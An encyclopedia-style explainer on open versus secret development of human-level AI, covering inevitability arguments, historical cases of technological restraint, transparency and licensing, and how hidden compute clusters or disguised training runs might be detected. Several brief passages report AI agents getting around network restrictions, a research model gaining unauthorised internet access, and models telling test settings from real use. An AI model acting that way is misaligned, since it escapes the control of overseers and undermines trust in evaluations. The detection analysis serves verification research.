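# Public oversight or secret development of advanced AI

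## What is the disagreement over open and secret AI development?

Human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that is at least as good as skilled people at nearly all cognitive work. Several companies are trying to build it, and researchers, executives and officials disagree about how much of that work outsiders should be able to see and control. Some believe that nobody can prevent human-level AI, so restrictions would only push the work into secrecy. Others believe that disclosure rules, licences and public accountability can shape who builds it and how.

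Writers define human-level AI differently. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition close to the one above. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an essay from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses the term for a system that matches the best human at every cognitive job. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human. Several arguments about bans concern superintelligence and apply only partly to human-level AI, since a government might allow one and forbid the other.

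Most of the dispute is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of private companies build them. Fortune (2026) named Anthropic, OpenAI and Google among the "frontier labs" in a June report on a US order about government review of new models. That September, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia joined them at the White House to discuss voluntary safety commitments, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Bommasani and colleagues counted models from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent among the frontier models of March 2025.

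### Three claims that people run together

One argument against restricting AI development is that somebody will build human-level AI whatever anyone decides, so restrictions affect only whether the work happens in public or in secret. The argument also depends on the claim that doing the work in public changes the outcome, such as how safe the system is or who ends up controlling it.

Even if somebody will eventually build human-level AI, restrictions could still change when it is built, who builds it and how much care the builder takes. Inevitability supports the displacement claim only if a developer stopped from working openly could continue in secret at roughly the same speed, which is a factual question about chips, electricity and staff.

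Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* argues that if democracies banned work on superintelligence, China would gain a monopoly, North Korea or Iran could proceed covertly, and criminals might build black-market versions from leaked code or in underground labs. These cases are not equally strong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, estimates that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A state can raise that sum much more easily than a gang can, though a gang with a stolen model would not need to.

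Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts something close to the inevitability claim but rejects the displacement claim. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) called humanity's passage into the age of powerful AI "inevitable". Ten months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable", but argued that the size of the risk depends heavily on how companies build AI and how societies govern it. The essay also proposes legislation with audits and speed limits, which would make little sense if rules could only hide the work.

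Others reject the inevitability claim. Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable," because regulation changes what is profitable and technology follows profit. Karpf also noted that Amodei's company was winning the race it proposed to slow, and questioned whether the industry should police itself. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects displacement as well, arguing that states could agree to halt and could check on one another by monitoring large clusters of chips. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* also lists a stop by agreement or outside force as a possible end to the race, though for countries it would take unprecedented coordination.

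*Making AI Inevitable* (2025) argues that if human-level AI becomes inevitable, it will be mainly because enough powerful competitors believed it was. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of US Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, found the same belief throughout industry testimony. It also reports that Senator Richard Blumenthal dismissed a pause because he thought it would not happen.

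People who accept the visibility claim disagree about whether it supports openness or secrecy. The AI Futures Project essay says its author once thought openness would provoke rivals into racing harder, and so would favour whoever cut corners on safety. The essay now argues that rivals will race about as hard as they can regardless, and that the Chinese government will find out what American companies are doing anyway, so secrecy mainly keeps the public uninformed.

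The right policy depends on which combination of these claims is true. If restrictions push AI development into secrecy, they do harm if public development is safer, and are futile if visibility makes no difference to safety. If openness speeds up a dangerous race, some secrecy might help.

### How a company makes a frontier model

An invented project will serve as the example from here on: a company is building a model named Heron.

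The company needs compute, the processing power used to train or run a model, which developers often count in arithmetic operations. It orders many thousands of specialised chips and installs them in a data centre with a large electricity supply. Both steps leave traces, in the chip maker's sales records and in the application for a grid connection. A government can block the sale, as the United States does with some exports to China, or send inspectors to the building. The proposed international agreement relies on this stage, but it cites a trend in which the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, inspectors who began with clusters of 90,000 chips would have to watch clusters of 30,000 a year later, and of 10,000 the year after.

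Training comes next. A model of this kind is a network of simple processing units, and its weights are the learned numbers that set the strength of the connections between them. A training program feeds the network huge amounts of text, images or other data and adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. The finished weights are valuable because anyone who has them and the right hardware can run the model. An authority could require developers to give notice or get permission before a training run that uses more than a set amount of compute. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that recent gains had come increasingly from refining models after the initial training and from using more compute when the models are run. A rule based only on the size of the initial training run would miss a growing share of what makes a model powerful.

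Testing follows training and partly overlaps with it. Staff measure what Heron can do, including whether it can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. They may also write a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Outsiders can run their own tests or look for flaws in the safety case. Neither group's tests reliably predict how a model will behave in real use, and the same report found that it had become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real ones.

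The company's engineers may now use Heron for months before any customer does. Using a model inside the company that developed it, before or without public release, is called internal deployment. Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, argue that developers have more incentive to keep models internal as the models get better at research, since selling access would give competitors the same tool. This is the easiest stage for outsiders to miss because it involves no new building or product launch. They learn of it from a required report, an on-site evaluator, or an employee who discloses it.

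If the company runs Heron on its own servers and sells access, it can watch for misuse and withdraw the model. If it publishes the weights instead, it cannot recall them and users can remove the safeguards more easily, so any outside check meant to prevent harm has to come before publication.

### Who can see what

The visibility of an AI project depends on what people can see and who can see it. They might see that the project exists, what its models can do, the evidence about the models' safety, and the decisions its managers make. Those who see this might be the public, a government, outside evaluators or rival developers.

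| | Public | Government | Outside evaluators | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Yes, from planning records | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Capabilities | No | Yes, from a private briefing | Yes, from their own tests | Partly, from staff who changed jobs |
| Safety evidence | A two-page summary | The same summary | The full file | The same summary |
| Decision to begin internal use | No | Told a month later | No | No |

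Neither "open" nor "secret" adequately describes Heron, because the data centre's location is public but almost nobody knows when the company's engineers began relying on the model.

Public oversight means that developers are checked by bodies whose rules and main findings the public can see. If a law required this of Heron's evaluators, they would still not have to publish everything. Frontier models are a dual-use technology, with both beneficial civilian uses and military or harmful ones. A full account of how Heron helped a tester design a pathogen would be an information hazard, meaning a risk that arises from the spread of true information. The evaluators could report that the danger exists without publishing the instructions.

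Suppose instead that the evaluators run the same tests but report only to a ministry. This is confidential oversight, in which a government or evaluator checks the system but withholds its rules or findings from the public. Heron may be just as safe, but people outside could not know whether the tests were serious or whether the ministry ignored a bad result.

Secret development is work whose existence, capabilities or risks are known only to the developer and those it chooses to tell. Heron's capabilities can therefore be secret even if the public knows about its data centre. Development can also be secret when the government has been told. The AI Futures Project essay predicts that the leaders of a human-level AI project would tell the White House, partly to protect themselves against whistleblowers, but not the public. This would still be secret development, because being briefed does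 not involve checking what the developer says. If officials tested the model themselves, the arrangement would become confidential oversight, although the public would see no more than before.

The essay favours a mix of openness and secrecy, in which the public would know what the newest systems can do, outside scientists could study them and criticise the safety case, and the weights would be kept secure from terrorists.

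### Publication, permission and consequences

A transparency rule requires developers to publish or report information, but not to obtain permission. Under such a rule, Heron's developer could publish alarming test results and still continue training. The AI Futures Project essay gives examples of what developers might have to provide: the scores of their best internal models, a safety case open to public comment, and monitored access for at least ten thousand outside researchers to models in internal use. Bommasani and colleagues recommend combining publication with outside evaluation and protection for whistleblowers, under the motto "trust but verify". Verification here means collecting evidence that a party is keeping to a rule or agreement. Without it, readers depend on the developer both to notice problems and to report them honestly. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and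 colleagues (2026) describe how AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and tests got around network restrictions between May and July 2026. Engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July, so a duty to publish could not have revealed that significance in May.

Under a licensing rule, a company needs an authority's permission to begin or continue an activity, such as a large training run, internal deployment or release. The choice of activity matters because a licence required only for release would not cover Heron's months of internal use. Unlike a transparency rule, licensing shifts the decision from the company to the authority. It does not necessarily make anything more public, because an authority can hear applications in private and give no reasons. The US review that Fortune described is not licensing, since companies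 take part voluntarily.

Accountability is a duty to explain decisions to someone who can impose consequences. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish it from answerability, which requires only an explanation. A written record of who approved a risky step provides that explanation, but if the record can change nothing, "the name is decoration". They also observe that independent evaluators can look and warn but cannot stop a company. This is true of the arrangement that Amodei (2026) announced for Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Outside evaluators get ongoing access much like an employee's, modelled on the supervisors who sometimes sit inside banks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported the access as permanent. It lets outsiders see far more, but does not itself give them the power to penalise anyone. The White House commitments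 of September 2026 also include outside scrutiny, through independent audits, along with oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The commitments are voluntary, so a company that broke them would face no legal penalty under the accord itself unless Washington gave it legal force, which the White House was then considering.

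## Can the development of human-level AI be prevented?

People who call human-level AI inevitable usually rely on some version of this argument:

1. Human-level AI is physically possible.
2. The knowledge and tools for building it are accumulating, and do not depend on any one person or company.
3. Whoever builds it expects to gain so much money or power that several groups will keep trying.
4. None of these groups can stop the others, so when one holds back, another takes its place.
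5. Therefore somebody will build it, unless scientific and technical work largely ceases everywhere.

Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 inventions that more than one person had made independently at roughly the same time. They concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place, regardless of who makes it. If so, stopping one AI company achieves little, because others have read the same papers and can buy the same chips.

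*Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, a later paper on the same pattern, describes discoveries as "virtually inevitable" when the knowledge and tools exist and an appreciable number of investigators are also paying attention to the problem. Money, law and reputation influence that attention, so this version leaves more room for prevention than the word "inevitable" suggests.

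The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that if people can create superhuman intelligence, they will, even if every government is in "deadly fear" of it. He thought competition would drive them, because advances in automation bring such economic and military advantages that outlawing them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". But he also thought that people were free to set the "initial conditions", and so could make the outcome less harmful.

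The most careful version of the argument that technology cannot be held back indefinitely is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), Bostrom proposed that humanity will obtain every important basic capability that is technologically possible, as long as scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease". Funding decisions can change the order in which technologies arrive. But while science in general continues, instruments and understanding improve until even a neglected technology takes very little effort to develop. The conjecture would still apply under a ban on AI alone, since work on physics, chips and the brain would continue.

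Bostrom also described how the conjecture could be false. A capability might be too hard to reach however long people tried, or people might never develop a technology that they could have developed. A ban on human-level AI that lasted forever would be an example of the second case, so anyone who cites the conjecture as proof that a ban must fail is assuming the conclusion.

### "Eventually" and "soon"

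Few people on either side of this debate now dispute that human-level AI is possible. In 1993, Vinge took seriously a minority view that the brain might be ten billion times more powerful than the computers of the day, so machines might never catch up. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues that governments should prevent AGI but reports a strong scientific consensus that it can be built.

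The argument's conclusion is weaker than it sounds because Bostrom's conjecture sets no date, and would hold whether human-level AI arrived in 2027 or in 2427. Bostrom accepts that if history were rerun, the Industrial Revolution might have come at a very different time and place, or not at all. The effects of a new capability may also depend on which technologies came before it and on the laws in place, and people may obtain a capability without ever using it.

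Suppose, for illustration, that a worldwide ban has a 2% chance of collapsing in any given year. The chance that it survives for *n* years is then 0.98ⁿ, which is 36% for 50 years and less than one in 500 million for 1,000 years. Such a ban is practically certain to fail eventually, but it lasts 50 years on average. Restrictions could therefore be worthwhile for the delay alone, even if human-level AI will come eventually.

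In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) describes it as a bad mental habit to assume that a delay is worthless unless it lasts forever. Grace also lists arguments against delay, including that safety research may work best just before dangerous systems exist, and that slowing the most careful developers would let reckless ones catch up. Whether a delay helps depends on who has to stop and what everyone does in the meantime.

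A delay can also change who builds human-level AI. If a rule stopped Heron's developer for five years, a different company might build it first, with safety methods and under laws that do not exist today.

### Joy's case for giving up a technology, and Kurzweil's reply

In the best-known exchange about whether people can give up a dangerous technology, Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wrote an essay for Wired (2000) about genetics, robotics and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms). Joy feared these technologies because their products might copy themselves, and because knowledge alone might be enough to cause mass destruction. Governments had developed most nuclear, biological and chemical weapons in their own laboratories, but companies were developing the new technologies for profit. Joy expected computers to be powerful enough to run an intelligent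 robot by 2030.

Joy drew a lesson from the atomic bomb. American physicists began work on it for fear that Hitler would get one first, but they carried on after Germany surrendered. Robert Oppenheimer, who led them, justified continuing by saying that the United Nations ought to know about atomic weapons before it was founded. Joy thought momentum was the more likely reason, since the first test was only weeks away. Joy saw no reliable defence against the new technologies and concluded that the only realistic course was "relinquishment", by which he meant limiting "development of the technologies that are too dangerous".

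In *Promise and Peril*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) shared the fears but opposed giving up broad fields of technology. He argued that doing so would push them "underground where development would continue unimpeded by ethics or regulation", leave deadly expertise to terrorists, and deprive patients of treatments. He also argued that nobody could stop nanotechnology in isolation, because it was growing out of the general trend towards smaller devices, in many separate projects.

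This is the displacement claim in its original form, but Kurzweil did not use it against all restrictions. In the same essay, he supported "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a guideline against building machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment. He also supported regulatory oversight and computer-assisted police surveillance. By Kurzweil's account, the two men disagreed only about how broad a ban should be.

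A ban on human-level AI would be hard to classify. Aguirre would forbid systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, and would allow capable "Tool AI" that lacks this combination. That rule is quite fine-grained on paper, but the forbidden and permitted systems would share chips, training methods and staff, and a company could move from one to the other in small steps.

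Kurzweil's warning is strongest for a technology with many independent developers. If each has a 95% chance of obeying a ban, regardless of what the others do, the chance that all of them obey is 77% with five developers and under 8% with fifty. Frontier AI is closer to the five-developer case for now, while nanotechnology as Kurzweil described it resembles the fifty-developer case. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* points out that only one or a few companies can do the leading work at several stages of the chip supply chain.

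AI Impacts, a research group, also doubts that research simply moves elsewhere when one country suppresses it. Most innovation in an industry happens in a few cities, and these clusters are difficult to rebuild elsewhere. During the covid pandemic, Russia and China had looser rules and approved vaccines before Western countries did, but their vaccines were less effective. AI Impacts attributes this to the West's stronger medical research. The best evidence for Kurzweil's view is that the Soviet Union kept developing biological weapons after signing a treaty against them, though a state with its own laboratories and secret police can continue banned research more easily than a start-up can.

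### Technologies that people delayed or abandoned

Large rewards do not always overcome caution. Grace gives a long list of valuable technologies that have gone unused. US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterial infection, from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Neglect can also cause delay. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year at the time.

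AI Impacts has studied three cases more closely. Its estimates of what people gave up, from AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, are enormous:

| Technology | Estimated value forgone | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering (cooling the planet artificially) | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed experiments |
| Nuclear power | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Public opposition and political decisions |
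| Challenge trials (infecting volunteers to test vaccines) | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives in the covid pandemic | Ethics boards |

These figures are rough. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) summarises the same research and puts the cost of restricting nuclear power at up to tens of billions of dollars a year for some countries. For challenge trials, it estimates "billions or trillions" of dollars and many thousands of lives lost.

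Nuclear power shows how rules about use can slow invention. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission projected that reactors would supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000. The actual share has been about 20% since the late 1980s, and no reactor begun after 1978 was completed until 2023. According to Korzekwa, each doubling of nuclear capacity cut the cost per kilowatt by a constant fraction until about 1970, as engineers learned from each plant. Then regulation and protest made plants more expensive, so companies built fewer, learned less, and failed to bring the cost down again. AI probably would not follow the same path, because a company can improve a model through internal use without selling it.

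Reputation held back geoengineering more than law did. Opponents said that nobody had shown it to be safe, but they also opposed experiments that might have done so. The taboo was fragile. In 2006 Paul Crutzen, an influential climate scientist, published a paper on using aerosols to limit warming, and within two years the number of papers on the subject had grown more than twentyfold.

*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the legal researcher Matthijs Maas, collects many further cases, several of them military. Governments considered or started between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological "death dust" weapons. In the early 1990s, the US defence research agency DARPA also ended a ten-year AI programme to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more applied computing.

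The motives in these cases varied widely. Some governments thought a weapon would cost too much or would not work, and others fell into bureaucratic infighting. English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Maas finds a genuine concern about risk, treaties, reputation or public pressure in only a few cases. Those cases show that such concerns can stop a technology, but they provide much less evidence for this than the full list appears to.

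### Can people forget how to build something?

A finished invention is usually harder to stop than a proposed one. Yet MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that even nuclear weapons can be partly uninvented, despite the common objection to disarmament that they can't be. Weapons designers need tacit knowledge, meaning skill that nobody can fully write down, such as how to ride a bicycle. If they stop work and die without training successors, a later government would have to go through something like the original invention again.

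*Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, written for general readers, offers the Soviet bomb as one piece of evidence. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American design. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe, had Stalin's full support and set out to copy that design. They still needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken. Part of the delay came from making plutonium in a country ruined by war, so missing skills explain only some of it. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several British scientists had worked on the American bomb.

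MacKenzie and Spinardi found nothing to rule out a crude nuclear device that people willing to take short cuts could build fairly quickly. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) treats the loss of skills as only one part of lasting disarmament, which also requires governments to dismantle the materials and institutions behind the weapons and to change what the weapons mean to people.

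Frontier AI developers presumably have tacit knowledge too, and a long halt would scatter it. But once a model has been trained, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy of its weights, whereas a bomb design still needs skilled people to turn it into a bomb. AI Impacts argues that regulators can generally prevent an invention much more easily than they can prevent copying. A ban on human-level AI would therefore have its best chance before the first such system exists.

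### How well the cases carry over to AI

These examples come from people who were looking for restraint. *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* explains that AI Impacts found its cases by brainstorming, asking around and searching for promising ones, so they can show that restraint happens but not how often. Many of the about 160 candidates on Maas's longlist still need proper investigation. Some explanations are also open to doubt. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers who saw petrol engines as more masculine and wanted to go touring, but poor batteries would explain it at least as well.

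Maas replies that the historical record is biased in the other direction. People remember the weapons that governments built and the treaties that failed, while cancelled projects are mostly forgotten or assumed in hindsight to have been unworkable. This is a fair point, but nobody can calculate how often prevention succeeds, because there is no complete list of the technologies that people might have built.

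Korzekwa considers weak incentives the biggest reason for doubt. Faster vaccine trials would have saved many lives, but it is unclear that Pfizer or Moderna would have earned much more. Much of the benefit of nuclear power is cleaner air, which a power company cannot sell. Geoengineering is a better test, because AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the gain to a large country at tens of billions or more. By those estimates, such a country would profit even if it paid for everything itself, but none has tried.

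AI developers can keep much more of the value they create. Investors expect them to. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic alone signed compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Maas adds that restraint was easier when a technology took a long and uncertain path to develop, with nothing to sell along the way, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. The first two conditions do not hold for AI, which already earns money at every stage and has several competing developers.

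Governments have less reason for certainty than this spending implies. AI Impacts observes that policymakers do not know whether human-level AI will bring the promised wealth on a timescale they care about. They know only that people say it will, as promoters of many other technologies have said of theirs.

A more serious difference between nuclear power and AI is how much regulatory failure the world could tolerate. Nuclear waste grows roughly in proportion to the number of plants, so a rule that prevents half the plants prevents about half the waste. Korzekwa notes that if a single powerful AI system could endanger everyone, regulation as successful as that of nuclear power would still be inadequate. This objection matters more to people who want to prevent human-level AI altogether than to those who want ten more years to prepare.

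Most of the evidence for worldwide pauses covers only about 50 years. Some critics of a longer AI ban believe that enforcing it would require a global police state, because better algorithms would eventually let someone build human-level AI on a personal computer. AI Impacts answers that algorithms improve because of talented people and a lot of money, and that both would move to other industries during a long halt. This would weaken the trend towards smaller training runs that worries the designers of AI treaties, but probably not end it, since ordinary computer science would continue.

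### The calls to slow down in September 2026

AI developers themselves now say that no developer can stop the others. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on AI companies to improve their frontier models more slowly. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed, and so did Elon Musk. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, supported the general idea but thought that its details were unfinished. Days earlier, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, had resigned from Anthropic and accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives".

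As Rosenbacke and colleagues describe the leaders' position, each company can slow its own work, but none can slow the others. A company that paused alone could lose its place at the frontier without making the world safer. Countries face the same difficulty, and Amodei thinks a perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down.

If the leaders mean what they say, this is a weaker case for inevitability than Vinge's. Vinge expected competitors to continue even when they were terrified. Companies that would all prefer a slower pace need someone to impose the same limit on all of them, and a government can do that within one country. But the leaders' statements are not strong evidence of what they would accept, because a promise to slow down if everyone else does commits them to nothing until everyone else agrees.

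Rosenbacke and colleagues also argue that investors will not let the companies slow down. That is too strong as a general rule, because OpenAI paused some of its work twice that summer and autumn. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, as Axios (2026) reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* From 20 September to 1 October it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI (2026) described that pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* and said that frontier training now runs without live internet access.

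The pauses show that a leading company can halt frontier training when its managers think something has gone wrong, and that it can sustain the halt for a week or two. They do not show that it could stay paused for a year while its rivals carried on. Nor do they show that progress slowed across the industry, since the pauses did not bind anyone else. The restart does not prove that AI is unstoppable either, because OpenAI was dealing with a specific failure and had not set out to give up the technology.

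Proposals for a lasting halt are meant to solve the problem that remains when only one company pauses. Under the draft international agreement on superintelligence described in the previous section, states would stop together and monitor one another's chips. Aguirre proposes hard caps on the compute used to train or run a model, which governments would enforce partly through security features in the chips. Developers of systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent would also be strictly liable for harm, so they would have to pay for it even if they had been careful. Governments could introduce liability and closer oversight immediately and negotiate the international limits later.

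Aguirre believes that political will is the main thing missing, and expects it to come only when people realise what the companies are building. Amodei thinks the more ambitious kinds of global agreement are unlikely. Rosenbacke and colleagues respond with a precedent from 1987, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites.

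## Could a large AI project be hidden from other governments?

Under their 1987 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union let inspectors look for missiles, which are large and have no civilian use. Inspectors under an AI agreement would look for computers, which have many civilian uses. If a state could hide enough of them, its rivals would have little reason to sign, and a ban would drive the work into secrecy, as its critics predict.

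A government can hide an AI project by concealing a data centre, or by running a known data centre and lying about what its chips are doing. Satellite pictures may expose a secret building, but they don't show how the chips inside are being used. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, borrows two terms for this from arms control. "Completeness" means that inspectors know about all the chips that could train a model, and "correctness" means that the chips are doing what their owners declared.

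### What a training project exposes

Suppose that training Heron takes 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, about fifty times the figure Belfield (2024) gives for OpenAI's GPT-4 in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Parshall calculates how many chips the developer would need if it could wait two years. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip that researchers treat as a standard unit, can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and Parshall assumes it achieves 40% of that in practice. One H100 would perform about 5 × 10²² operations in 740 days, so the developer would need roughly 20,000 of them.

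Each chip and its share of the surrounding server use about 1 kilowatt, and cooling adds about 60%. The project therefore draws 32 megawatts (MW) day and night, as much as 26,000 American homes. A developer that wanted to finish in three months would need about 160,000 chips and 260 MW, which would make the project far more conspicuous. Belfield forecast in 2024 that the largest training run of 2030 could draw 5,000 MW, as much as the largest nuclear power plants produce.

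The chips come from a narrow supply chain. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, and three firms make the specialised memory. Belfield compares this with nuclear technology, where each item on the international export-control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

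Sales records reveal more about who owns AI chips than about where the chips are. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It matched only 15% of the total to particular buildings, but it looked only for large ones.

Chips are also smuggled in large numbers. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90% confidence, that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025, in breach of US export controls. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's AI compute and 33 times what the two-year project needs.

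Smuggled chips may still end up in buildings that are easy to see. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* described projects in Xinjiang that became publicly known, though nobody explained where the chips would come from. People familiar with US investigations doubted that any organised network could supply 115,000 of them. Epoch AI's lowest estimate of smuggled chips is more than twice that number, but the total may include chips from many separate smugglers.

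Satellite images mainly show the building and its cooling equipment. Parshall estimates that 20,000 chips would need at least 4,000 square metres of floor space, plus over 1,000 for cooling. Large cooling towers are unusual except on very big buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cite US survey data in which 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, against 3% of smaller ones. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study from the Federation of American Scientists, recommends using satellite images, alongside other methods, as an independent check on permits and company statements.

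Networking and staff leave traces too. Chips that train one model conventionally must exchange updates after every step, so developers put them in one building with very fast links. Parshall allows for one visit a year by technicians to repair servers for every 16 chips, which would mean about 1,250 visits a year for Heron. Electricians, internet providers and maintenance workers might all notice an unusual installation, and any of them could tell others about it.

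### How small a hidden project would have to be

In published estimates, whether a project could be hidden depends mostly on its size. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes data centres with 100,000 chips as easy to find, those with 10,000 as probably fairly easy, and those with 1,000 as uncertain. It predicts serious difficulty below 100. It also predicts that authorities would locate the large ones within days or weeks of an agreement. These estimates are based on judgement rather than testing.

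Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar threshold from satellite evidence. They conclude that outsiders can reliably detect sites above about 10 MW, which they equate with 10,000 H100s. (They assume 1 kilowatt per chip, while Parshall, who includes cooling, assumes 1.6.) The threshold rests on one public project, in which a computer program detected every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all those below. Intelligence agencies may do better. But the data centres in that sample were not disguised, and Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state might hide 10,000 or even 100,000 chips.

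Scher and Thiergart are more pessimistic, arguing in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that a state could probably hide separate clusters of 5,000 chips if it already had the chips. They conclude that inspectors should track chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for buildings.

Parshall asks how many random inspections would expose a project split among many small sites. If hidden chips are at *k* sites, and inspectors visit a fraction *f* of all the places where they might be, the chance of missing every site is (1 − *f*)ᵏ. Splitting a project up therefore gives inspectors more chances to find a site, although each one is harder to find. A run of 10²⁶ operations, a tenth the size of Heron's, might need 130 small sites among 235,000 possible ones. Inspectors who visited 2.3% of the possible sites would then have a 95% chance of finding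 at least one. That would take fewer than 3,000 visits a year for two years, while the US workplace safety agency makes about 30,000 a year.

Parshall's estimate is sensitive to its assumptions. It rises to about 6,700 visits a year if the sites could be in a wider range of premises, and to about 40,000 for a training run one-tenth as large. The calculation also assumes that inspectors who enter the right building always find the chips, and it leaves out projects that generate their own electricity.

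A power company has found loads of this size before. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing electricity at some 4,000 sites, each using about as much as 16 AI chips would. The company compared the electricity it sent down each line with what its customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by over 80%. But it owned the lines and trusted its own instruments. Parshall's method likewise suits a government searching its own country. China could use it to check on the United States only if it trusted American meter readings.

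The AI Futures Project's Plan A, published in July 2026, imagines a deal in which the United States and China bring nearly all AI chips under joint monitoring. A reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the group's estimate of how much compute China could hide in total. The group thinks a competent Chinese effort that began a year before the deal could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The estimate assumes that American officials also do their job well. In the post itself, the group reports that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain quite uncertain.

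Those percentages of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count come to between 20,000 and 280,000 chips, and 20,000 is enough for Parshall's two-year run. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed to the plan, reports the group's answer that a hidden project with 1.5% of a country's chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That answer assumes that compute largely sets the pace of research and that the hidden project cannot borrow many better methods from researchers working in the open.

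On these estimates, a state could probably continue some frontier work in secret, but much more slowly than in the open. Most companies would find it harder, since they have no intelligence service and can't order their own government's inspectors to stay away.

### A known data centre with a hidden use

Inspectors cannot tell what chips are being used for just by counting them. A company might declare that a data centre only runs finished models for customers, then use part of it to train a new one. Inspectors can look for this in the data centre's power use, which rises and falls regularly during training as thousands of chips calculate together, exchange updates, and start again. Chips that answer customers' requests do not normally work in sync.

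Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested the idea in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026). They found that a power meter outside the chips could detect training hidden within ordinary use, despite many attempts to disguise it, although one kind of disguise made detection less effective. In a long training run, their method caught most of the disguised cases within a day. This is much faster than any estimate for finding an unknown building, but someone has to install the meter first and prevent tampering. The power readings also don't show what a model can do or what its owners want it for.

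### Why detection could become harder

If better training methods keep cutting the required compute by two-thirds a year, the rate cited earlier, the 20,000-chip project would need about 6,700 chips after one year, fewer than satellites can reliably detect. Parshall assumes that a treaty restricting research would slow the improvement to 50% a year. The project would then stay above 10,000 chips for about two years. More efficient chips would shorten both periods.

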